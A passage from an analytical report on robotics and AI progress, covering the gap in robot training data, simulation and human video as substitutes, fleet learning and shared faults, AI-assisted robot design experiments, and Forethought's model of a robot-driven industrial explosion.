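Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that general-purpose robots are much further away than these curves suggest. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The largest teleoperation dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data.

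The Stanford Emerging Technology Review says one of Meta's Llama models was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need nearly 90,000 years to read them all.

A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. The table shows how long different sources would take to gather that much data, assuming each robot in the last three rows records for 16 hours a day. Package-sorting machines made by Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years.

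| Source | Hours per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambi's machines, on average | 48,000 | 18,000 years |
| Generalist, at 10,000 hours a week | 520,000 | 1,700 years |
| 10,000 robots | 58 million | 15 years |
| 100,000 robots | 580 million | 1.5 years |
| 1 million robots | 5.8 billion | 8 weeks |

Fleet size alone makes the gap look smaller than it is. Amazon already has a million robots, according to VerWey, but a warehouse robot that carries shelves learns nothing about folding shirts. The evidence on redundant data also suggests that it would learn little more from a million trips than from a thousand.

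It is also not known whether a robot that could do almost anything would need 100,000 years of data. Goldberg's comparison shows how much less data robots have than language models, but it doesn't estimate how much robots need. GEN-1 mastered several simple tasks with 57 years of data, though such a robot might need far more.

### Filling the gap without robots

Robots can get much of their knowledge from the web by starting from a vision-language model. In one comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, a network that started this way succeeded 44 percent of the time at skills recorded on other robots, while one that did not never succeeded. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that replacing a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with a 552-billion-parameter one raised a robot's success at plugging in a charger from 4 in 10 attempts to 9 in 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure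 the gain precisely, but if more trials confirm it, the advances in computing and algorithms that improve language models also directly improve robots, without any robot collecting more data.

Simulation is another cheap source of training data. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single network on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking and flying. Handling objects is harder, because an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulators cannot yet model friction and small deformations that accurately, so skills learned in simulation often fail on physical robots, a problem known as the *sim-to-real gap*. Simulation can still save robot time in testing. While developing Gemini Robotics 1.5, DeepMind ran over 90 percent of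 its trials in simulation, after checking that simulated trials ranked models in nearly the same order as trials on real robots.

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg doubts that computers can recover precise finger movements from it. Recent results are better than his doubts suggest. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and added video of people at work.

| How the training labeled the video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
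|---|---|---|---|---|
| With estimated hand motions | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| With learned codes for what changes between frames | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

The first row supports Goldberg, since more video eventually stopped helping when the model had to learn from estimates of hand motion. The second row shows a way around this problem, because the model learned the effects of movements without needing the exact position of each finger. *UniWAM* (2026) found that human video made a model worse when it had little robot data and helped only at larger scale. In *CLAP* (2026), which trained models to predict what a robot's camera will see next, human video could not replace robot data. Video can therefore reduce the need for robot data, but it did not eliminate that need in these experiments.

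### Whether deployment feeds learning

Goldberg's preferred solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs, use older engineering methods to make them reliable enough to sell, and let them collect data as they go. The data improve the robots, which then sell better and collect more. This "data flywheel" is part of the loop that VerWey describes between better AI, investment and hardware. Ambi's machines, for example, began with sorting packages and moved on to stacking them. (Goldberg has a stake in the company.)

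Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how strongly sales respond to better performance. Let *D* be the data gathered so far, and suppose that errors halve whenever *D* quadruples, as in the mouse task. If each halving of errors makes the fleet *m* times as large, then

d*D*/d*t* = *kDᵃ*, with *a* = log *m* / log 4.

This is Kurzweil's loop again. Each time errors halve, growth slows if the fleet only doubles (*a* is 0.5), is steadily exponential if the fleet quadruples, and accelerates if it more than quadruples. Sales probably respond unevenly to falling error rates. Halving GEN-0's average failure rate of 36 percent would still leave a robot too unreliable for most factories, but the fall to 1 percent could open many markets at once.

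The best evidence that robots improve from their own work comes from Physical Intelligence. When Ai and colleagues trained a new model without recordings of earlier models running on their own, it did worse on every task they compared, especially in tasks finished per hour. But those recordings came from tests rather than work for paying customers. Some also came from specialized models that had already practiced the same tasks, so the new model was partly imitating stronger models.

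There is much less evidence for the other half of the loop, in which better robots lead to many more robots at work. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a service that lets companies upload recordings from their own robots and adapt the shared model to them. The loop may be about to start, but Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October 2026, when it was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

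Privacy could also weaken the loop. A household robot films the inside of people's homes as it learns, and a factory's recordings may reveal its methods to competitors who use the same model. The Stanford review notes that rules on personal data differ between regions, so a company may be unable to pool all its robots' recordings. If customers refuse to share their data, their robots still benefit from the common model but don't help improve it.

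### Rare events and copied faults

Driverless cars are the largest test of shared learning in practice, and Waymo's fleet had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Sharing helps most with rare events. A fleet that has driven that far would encounter a once-in-10-million-mile event about 27 times, whereas a single car driving 50,000 miles a year would encounter it once in 200 years.

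Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Shared learning does not explain all of this difference. Goldberg notes that Waymo also relies on remote human helpers and, reportedly, on conventional engineering alongside learned models.

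Robots that share what they learn also share mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault. If they learned separately, about ten would have it, and the rest could keep working. If they all run the same network, there is a 1 percent chance that they all have the fault, and otherwise none do. The expected number of faulty robots is ten in both cases, but the second case can shut down the whole service. A company can lower the risk by trying each update on a few robots first, though a rare fault may not show up in a small trial.

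Robots that share a network can still differ in wear, so a command that works with a new gripper may let an object slip from a worn one. The differences in wear among Google's arms probably helped their network, because it had to learn to correct its aim using camera images of the gripper. A fleet of new robots would not provide that experience until the robots aged.

In 2025 Goldberg said Waymo's cars could learn to merge onto highways from data collected on other roads. Fortune reported that California barred the cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year. The cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

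A shared fault could explain why several cars made the same kind of mistake, though the reports do not establish the cause. Once engineers have a fix, they can send it to every car, which is impossible with human drivers, but finding the fix can take longer than sending it. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and one still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

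## Whether AI-assisted robot design would speed progress up

A company can send a better neural network to every robot in its fleet overnight, but the update doesn't change the robots' hardware. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that people still design almost every robot by hand, through months or years of prototypes and tests. If AI could do this work in minutes, robot hardware might improve much faster. The speedup would depend on what share of the time between an idea and a tested robot is spent on design.

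### How a computer designs a robot

A design program needs a way to describe a robot's body as data, such as a list of parts and joints. It also needs a simulator that predicts how the body will move, a score such as the distance covered in ten seconds, and a rule for changing the body to raise the score. The program repeatedly simulates, scores and changes the design.

Every body also needs a controller, the software that drives its motors. A controller tuned for short legs may make a long-legged robot fall over, so a fair test of a new body requires a new controller. Designing the two together is called co-design. Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it as two nested searches,

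max over *ψ* of (max over *π* of *J*(*ψ*, *π*)),

where *ψ* is the body, *π* is the controller and *J* is how well the pair performs. The inner search finds the best controller for one body, and the outer search compares bodies. If training a controller takes an hour, comparing 1,000 bodies takes 1,000 hours of computing.

Programs change a robot's body in three main ways. Evolutionary methods make random changes to the best designs and keep the new designs that score well. Gradient methods calculate which small change to each dimension would raise the score. A language model can read the test results and propose a new design, using what it has learned about engineering from text.

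### Evolved creatures and the first printed robots

In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature was built from a short set of instructions that could reuse parts, so one description of a leg could produce four legs. Sims started with about 300 creatures, and each generation he kept the best fifth and replaced the rest with altered copies and crosses of the survivors. A hundred generations took about three hours on 32 processors. Some creatures evolved to swim, walk, jump or follow a light, but Sims noted that creatures would also evolve to exploit any error in the simulator.

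Nobody built Sims's creatures, but six years later Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved robots that a 3D printer could make. They began with 200 empty designs, and random changes added bars, motors and artificial neurons. After 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulations, they printed three of the winning designs. Each took 12 to 22 hours to print, and a person only had to snap in the motors.

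| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality, adjusted for size | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |

Of the three robots, the one that did worst in simulation went farthest in reality. The other two slipped, because the simulator modeled friction badly. Three is too small a sample to establish a rule, but a search that keeps the highest scores will tend to select designs that benefit from the simulator's errors. A more thorough search can therefore widen the gap between simulated and real performance.

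### A walking robot in ten attempts

Matthews and colleagues used gradients instead of evolution to design a robot, and needed only ten simulations. Their program starts with a flat rectangle, 20 cm by 14 cm, made of 2,816 elastic particles, and scatters 64 round holes and 64 round muscles over it at random. Each hole takes three numbers (two for position and one for radius) and each muscle takes two (position only), so 64 × 3 + 64 × 2 = 320 numbers describe the robot.

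The holes have soft edges. A particle at distance *d* from the center of a hole of radius *r* keeps a fraction (*d*/*r*)² of its mass, and the program deletes particles that would keep less than 0.1. Halfway to the edge, a particle keeps a quarter of its mass. With hard edges, moving a hole slightly would usually change nothing, so the program could not determine which direction was better.

Each attempt then starts with a forward pass, which simulates about one second of movement in 1,024 steps while the muscles swell and shrink, and scores the robot by its average forward speed. A backward pass then works back through those steps to calculate how a small change in each of the 320 numbers would have altered the speed. This is backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks. Getting the same information by changing one number at a time would take 320 extra simulations. The program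 then adjusts all 320 numbers at once and simulates the new robot.

After nine revisions, which took less than 30 seconds in total on a laptop, the first robot had gone from hardly moving to 0.5 body lengths per second. Over 100 random starts, the final speed averaged 0.45 body lengths per second. The average was 0.31 when the team froze the muscles and let only the shape change, and 0.08 when they froze the shape. The robots usually ended up with two or three legs, although nothing in the program specified legs.

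The team built the first design at a quarter of its simulated size, as a silicone body driven by pumped air. It moved significantly farther than a built copy of the random starting design, but that design was easy to beat because it had barely moved. The team also made the test conditions resemble the simulation, coating the robot and the ground in cornstarch to match the simulated friction and using rails to keep the robot straight. The result shows that a computer can design a working body very quickly, but not that the body is better than one an engineer would have designed.

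### Language models as designers

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), the largest physical test so far, gave four general-purpose coding agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, 132 types of parts compatible with toy bricks. For each task, an agent had to design a robot and a timed motor program to cross one obstacle, such as a wall, a rope or a seesaw. It could run 30 simulations, and if it failed, it got 30 more and could add a 3D-printed part of its own design. People then built every robot that passed in simulation.

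| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed in simulation | 98% | 70% | 48% |
| Simulated passes that also crossed the real obstacle | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| All tasks that ended with a working physical robot | 75% | 48% | 20% |

Random search and an evolutionary algorithm passed no tasks with 30 simulations, and at most 20 percent of the easy ones with 300. The agents' advantage seems to come mainly from engineering knowledge. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded with its first idea in 57 percent of its runs, and trying more ideas did not predict success. But knowledge alone was not enough, because a single answer without simulation solved at most two of the 30 tasks.

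Nehme and colleagues built 15 robots that had passed in a simulator based on published data about the parts, but none crossed its obstacle in 44 tries. Tires slipped, gears came apart and joints separated. An agent then corrected the simulator by requesting measurements and comparing simulations with videos of the failures. One connecting pin, for example, resisted less than a fifth of the twisting force the simulator had assumed.

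With the corrected simulator, 73 percent of new easy and medium designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality. The agents then watched videos of the failures and redesigned those robots once, which raised the figure to 93 percent. Because the agents had just seen the robots fail on the same course, the 93 percent measures how well they recover from failure, not how often a new design works the first time.

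Each robot was also designed for a single obstacle and had no sensors. When each agent had to design one robot for all ten easy obstacles, the best robot crossed only six, because the obstacles had conflicting requirements. For instance, crossing a narrow bridge requires a narrow robot, while crossing a wall requires a long reach. Designers of commercial robots have to resolve many such conflicts.

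*Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results for continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like a tentacle. Language models often proposed physically invalid designs, and giving the model feedback from a simulator improved them. According to Nehme and colleagues, Chen's team built three of these robots and reported a gap between simulation and reality.

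There is little evidence that AI-assisted design beats human designers. Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *RoboMoRe* that bodies and movements designed with a language model significantly outperformed human-engineered ones on eight tasks. But neither Matthews's team nor Nehme's compared its physical robots with robots people had designed for the same job. A product also has to be safe, durable and cheap to make.

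### How much faster the whole cycle would get

If design takes a fraction *f* of the time from idea to tested robot, and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

When *f* is 0.1, even instantaneous design speeds progress up by a factor of only 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11. A company that used to finish ten robots in a given time would finish eleven.

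In practice, the share of time spent on design varies widely. Matthews's program needed less than 30 seconds, but the silicone took 2.7 hours to cure, not counting the time to print the molds. Nehme's agents spent about 250 hours on the first round of 120 tasks, or 2.1 hours each, while people spent about 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots, or 1.8 hours each.

| Case | Design | Building and testing | Gain if design took no time |
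|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews's silicone robot | under 30 seconds | over 2.7 hours | under 1.004× |
| Robot with *f* = 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 1.11× |
| Nehme's brick robots | 2.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.2× |

Brick robots are an unusually favorable case because the parts are already available and nobody has to certify the result. A company developing a new humanoid has to order motors and gears, have custom parts made and test the robot for safety. To go much faster, it would have to shorten those steps too. The times in this example are invented.

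| Step | Now | Instant design | AI helps throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Getting parts | 15 weeks | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Building | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Testing | 15 weeks | 15 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Certification | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 50 weeks | 45 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Gain | – | 1.11× | 2× |

AI could save time on parts by choosing ones that are in stock. It could also shorten assembly by simplifying designs, which Nehme's agents did not try to do. Their median robot had 114 pieces and took about 80 minutes to assemble. The leanest successful design for the same task typically had fewer pieces, by a factor of 2.6, and would take about half an hour at the same pace per piece.

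Testing is harder to speed up. Running a robot for 1,000 hours takes about six weeks, and better AI can't shorten that. Ten robots can accumulate 1,000 hours in about four days, but each would run for only 100 hours, so the test would miss a bearing that fails after 500. Certification depends partly on such tests and on regulators, who may want more evidence when a computer designed the machine.

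The 1.11 figure is based on a fixed number of prototypes, so it leaves out the time saved by building fewer. If better simulation lets a company finish a product with two prototypes instead of four, the project takes half as long even if each prototype takes the same time as before. The corrected simulator in Nehme's experiment had a similar effect. A team needs five attempts on average if each has a 20 percent chance of working, but only 1.4 if the chance is 73 percent. AI may therefore contribute most to robot design by reducing the number of failed prototypes rather than by speeding up drawing.

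Companies may also prefer not to redesign their robots often. Liu and colleagues favor co-design, but they note that keeping one body lets engineers reuse controllers and data, lets factories make it in large numbers, and allows evidence of its safety to accumulate. Lengthening a humanoid's thighs shifts its weight and changes how every movement works, which makes some of the existing controllers, data and safety evidence less useful.

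Doubling the speed of the design cycle doubles the rate of hardware progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of robots would have to make the next one easier to design. Liu and colleagues propose that a design program could learn from earlier bodies which changes are likely to help, and call this "physical recursive self-improvement". Nehme and colleagues ran a small test of the idea by letting agents keep notes from easier levels. Agents with notes passed 13 of 28 tasks, and agents without them passed 12. This rules out a large effect but not a small one, and there is no sign yet that experience compounds.

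### Robots that build robots

Progress could also accelerate if robots built more robots. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou where its own robots help to assemble others. Its planned capacity is over 10,000 robots a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes, according to MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026). At that pace the line would need about 1,700 hours to make 10,000, or roughly one shift a day over a year. The ten-minute interval doesn't measure how long each robot takes to build, because many are on the line at once.

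The factory is far from reproducing itself. People still work there, and UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* describes the robots unloading, stacking and carrying components, alongside robot arms and automated carts. UBTECH credits its pace to China's many suppliers of gears, actuators and sensors, which its robots do not make.

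The robot industry as a whole has grown steadily, but slowly by the standards of AI. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 that year, up 11 percent. In 2024 they installed 542,000, 2 percent below the 2022 record, according to the federation's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025).

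Nearly all of the increase came from China, which installed 354,000 robots, 20 percent more than in 2024. The rest of the world installed about 246,000, almost the same as the year before. The federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which works out at growth of about 7 percent a year after 2026. (China's statistics office counted 635,000 industrial robots made there in the first seven months of 2026 alone, so it must be using a broader definition.)

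Spending on industrial robots is also small. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the yearly market for industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, about 4 percent of what the five hyperscalers invested in 2025.

### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that growth could become far faster once AI can do all physical work. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and headsets, and brings most of them up to the level of the best. Forethought guesses that this could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more such factories. In the third, machines become very small, because small things can reproduce faster.

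Forethought expects a feedback loop in robot design to start later and more slowly than the one in AI software. Data on physical work are scarcer than data on office work, so physical jobs will be harder to automate. Robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, compared with a year or less for algorithms. Finally, a laboratory can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid design would need years to manufacture millions of robots.

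Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. One compares the value factories produce in a year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturing produced value equal to about 48 percent of its physical capital, so if it made nothing but more capital, that capital would double in about two years. Forethought thinks round-the-clock work and better management by AI would cut this to a year or less.

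The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because new factories are expensive and building them quickly costs more, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers. Its conclusions range from about one year to a few years.

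Growth would then speed up as experience made robots cheaper. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. For example, the first doubling might take a year, and doubling times might halve after every three doublings.

| Doublings | Time for each | Time for all three | Robots, starting from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12 months | 3 years | 800,000 |
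| 4–6 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 6.4 million |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 9 months | 51 million |
| 10–12 | 6 weeks | 4.5 months | 410 million |

In terms of Kurzweil's loop, the number of robots *R* grows as d*R*/d*t* = *kRᵃ* with *a* = 1 + 1/3. The exponent is above 1 whenever experience lowers costs at all. Even if robot technology never improved, growth would be exponential (*a* = 1), because each robot adds to the workforce that builds the next. The software loop lacks this baseline growth because copying an algorithm doesn't improve it.

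Forethought bases its upper limit on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it thinks self-reproducing machines might eventually do the same. These animals show that physics allows such speeds, but they grow from food that is already chemically complex, while a robot needs refined metals, magnets and chips.

### What could slow the doubling

Raw materials and energy would probably not stop the early doublings. A billion robots weighing 70 kg each would contain 70 million tonnes of material, less than 4 percent of the weight of steel the world makes in a year. If each robot drew 500 watts, the world's current electricity supply of about 3.5 trillion watts could run 7 billion. It would take 16 doublings to reach that number from 100,000 humanoids. Long before then, however, the robots would compete with everyone else for electricity, and new mines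 and power plants take years to build.

Supply chains are a more serious problem. For robots to double in number every year, the output of everything they contain must also double, or designers must find substitutes. Roller screws, tactile sensors and lithography machines are already scarce, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Robots could eventually help with all of this, but Forethought acknowledges that one slowly improving kind of equipment could hold back the rest.

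This objection also weakens its first estimate, which counts only manufacturing capital. Factories also depend on roads, mines, ports and power lines. All the buildings and equipment in the American economy are worth more than three years of its output, so a robot economy that had to reproduce all of them would take over three years to double without productivity gains. Doubling would take twice as long if people consumed half of the output.

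Doubling the world's industrial robots in a year would take 5 million new ones, about eight times as many as factories installed in 2025. Nobody forecasts demand close to that, but the forecasts are for today's robots, which can do only a few jobs. A machine that could do any manual job and paid for itself within a year would keep selling as long as there was work it could do more cheaply than people. The sales figures show that no industrial explosion has begun, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if such a machine existed.

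The whole argument depends on that condition, and current robots are well short of it. Until robots can do nearly all the work, the remaining human jobs limit growth, just as building and testing limit the design cycle. If robots did 90 percent of the work of making a robot, the same number of people could make at most ten times as many, which would be a huge gain but not a self-sustaining loop.

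### From faster robotics to faster AI

Robots could become much better or more numerous without making AI models more capable. At present, robotics benefits more from AI models than it contributes to them. The agents in Nehme's experiment were ordinary coding models, and language models will probably design better robots as they get better at engineering.

Robotics could speed up AI mainly by supplying compute. Forethought expects robot-built factories and power plants to increase the world's energy and computing power rapidly. A smaller effect could come sooner if robots helped build data centers. Cutting a large site's construction time from two years to one would make its compute available a year earlier. Faster construction would also weaken Epoch AI's argument that growth must slow because bigger projects take longer. But data centers would still need chips, and robots with better hands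 would do little to increase the supply of lithography machines, which is limited by optics and precision.

Robots could also run physical experiments, such as tests of new chip materials, around the clock. This would help most where a shortage of lab workers or instruments slows the work, which is seldom the case in research on algorithms. Revenue from robots could also pay for more compute, though the market would have to be far larger than it is today. Recordings from the robots could teach models about the physical world.

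All these routes are slow compared with the software loop. Even on Forethought's assumptions, going from 100,000 humanoids to 100 million would take more than five years after robots learned to do all physical work. If AI could speed up its own research as much as Forethought expects, most of the speedup would come before robots had added much to the supply of chips. If software progress stalled for lack of compute, robots that could build more compute would matter a great deal.
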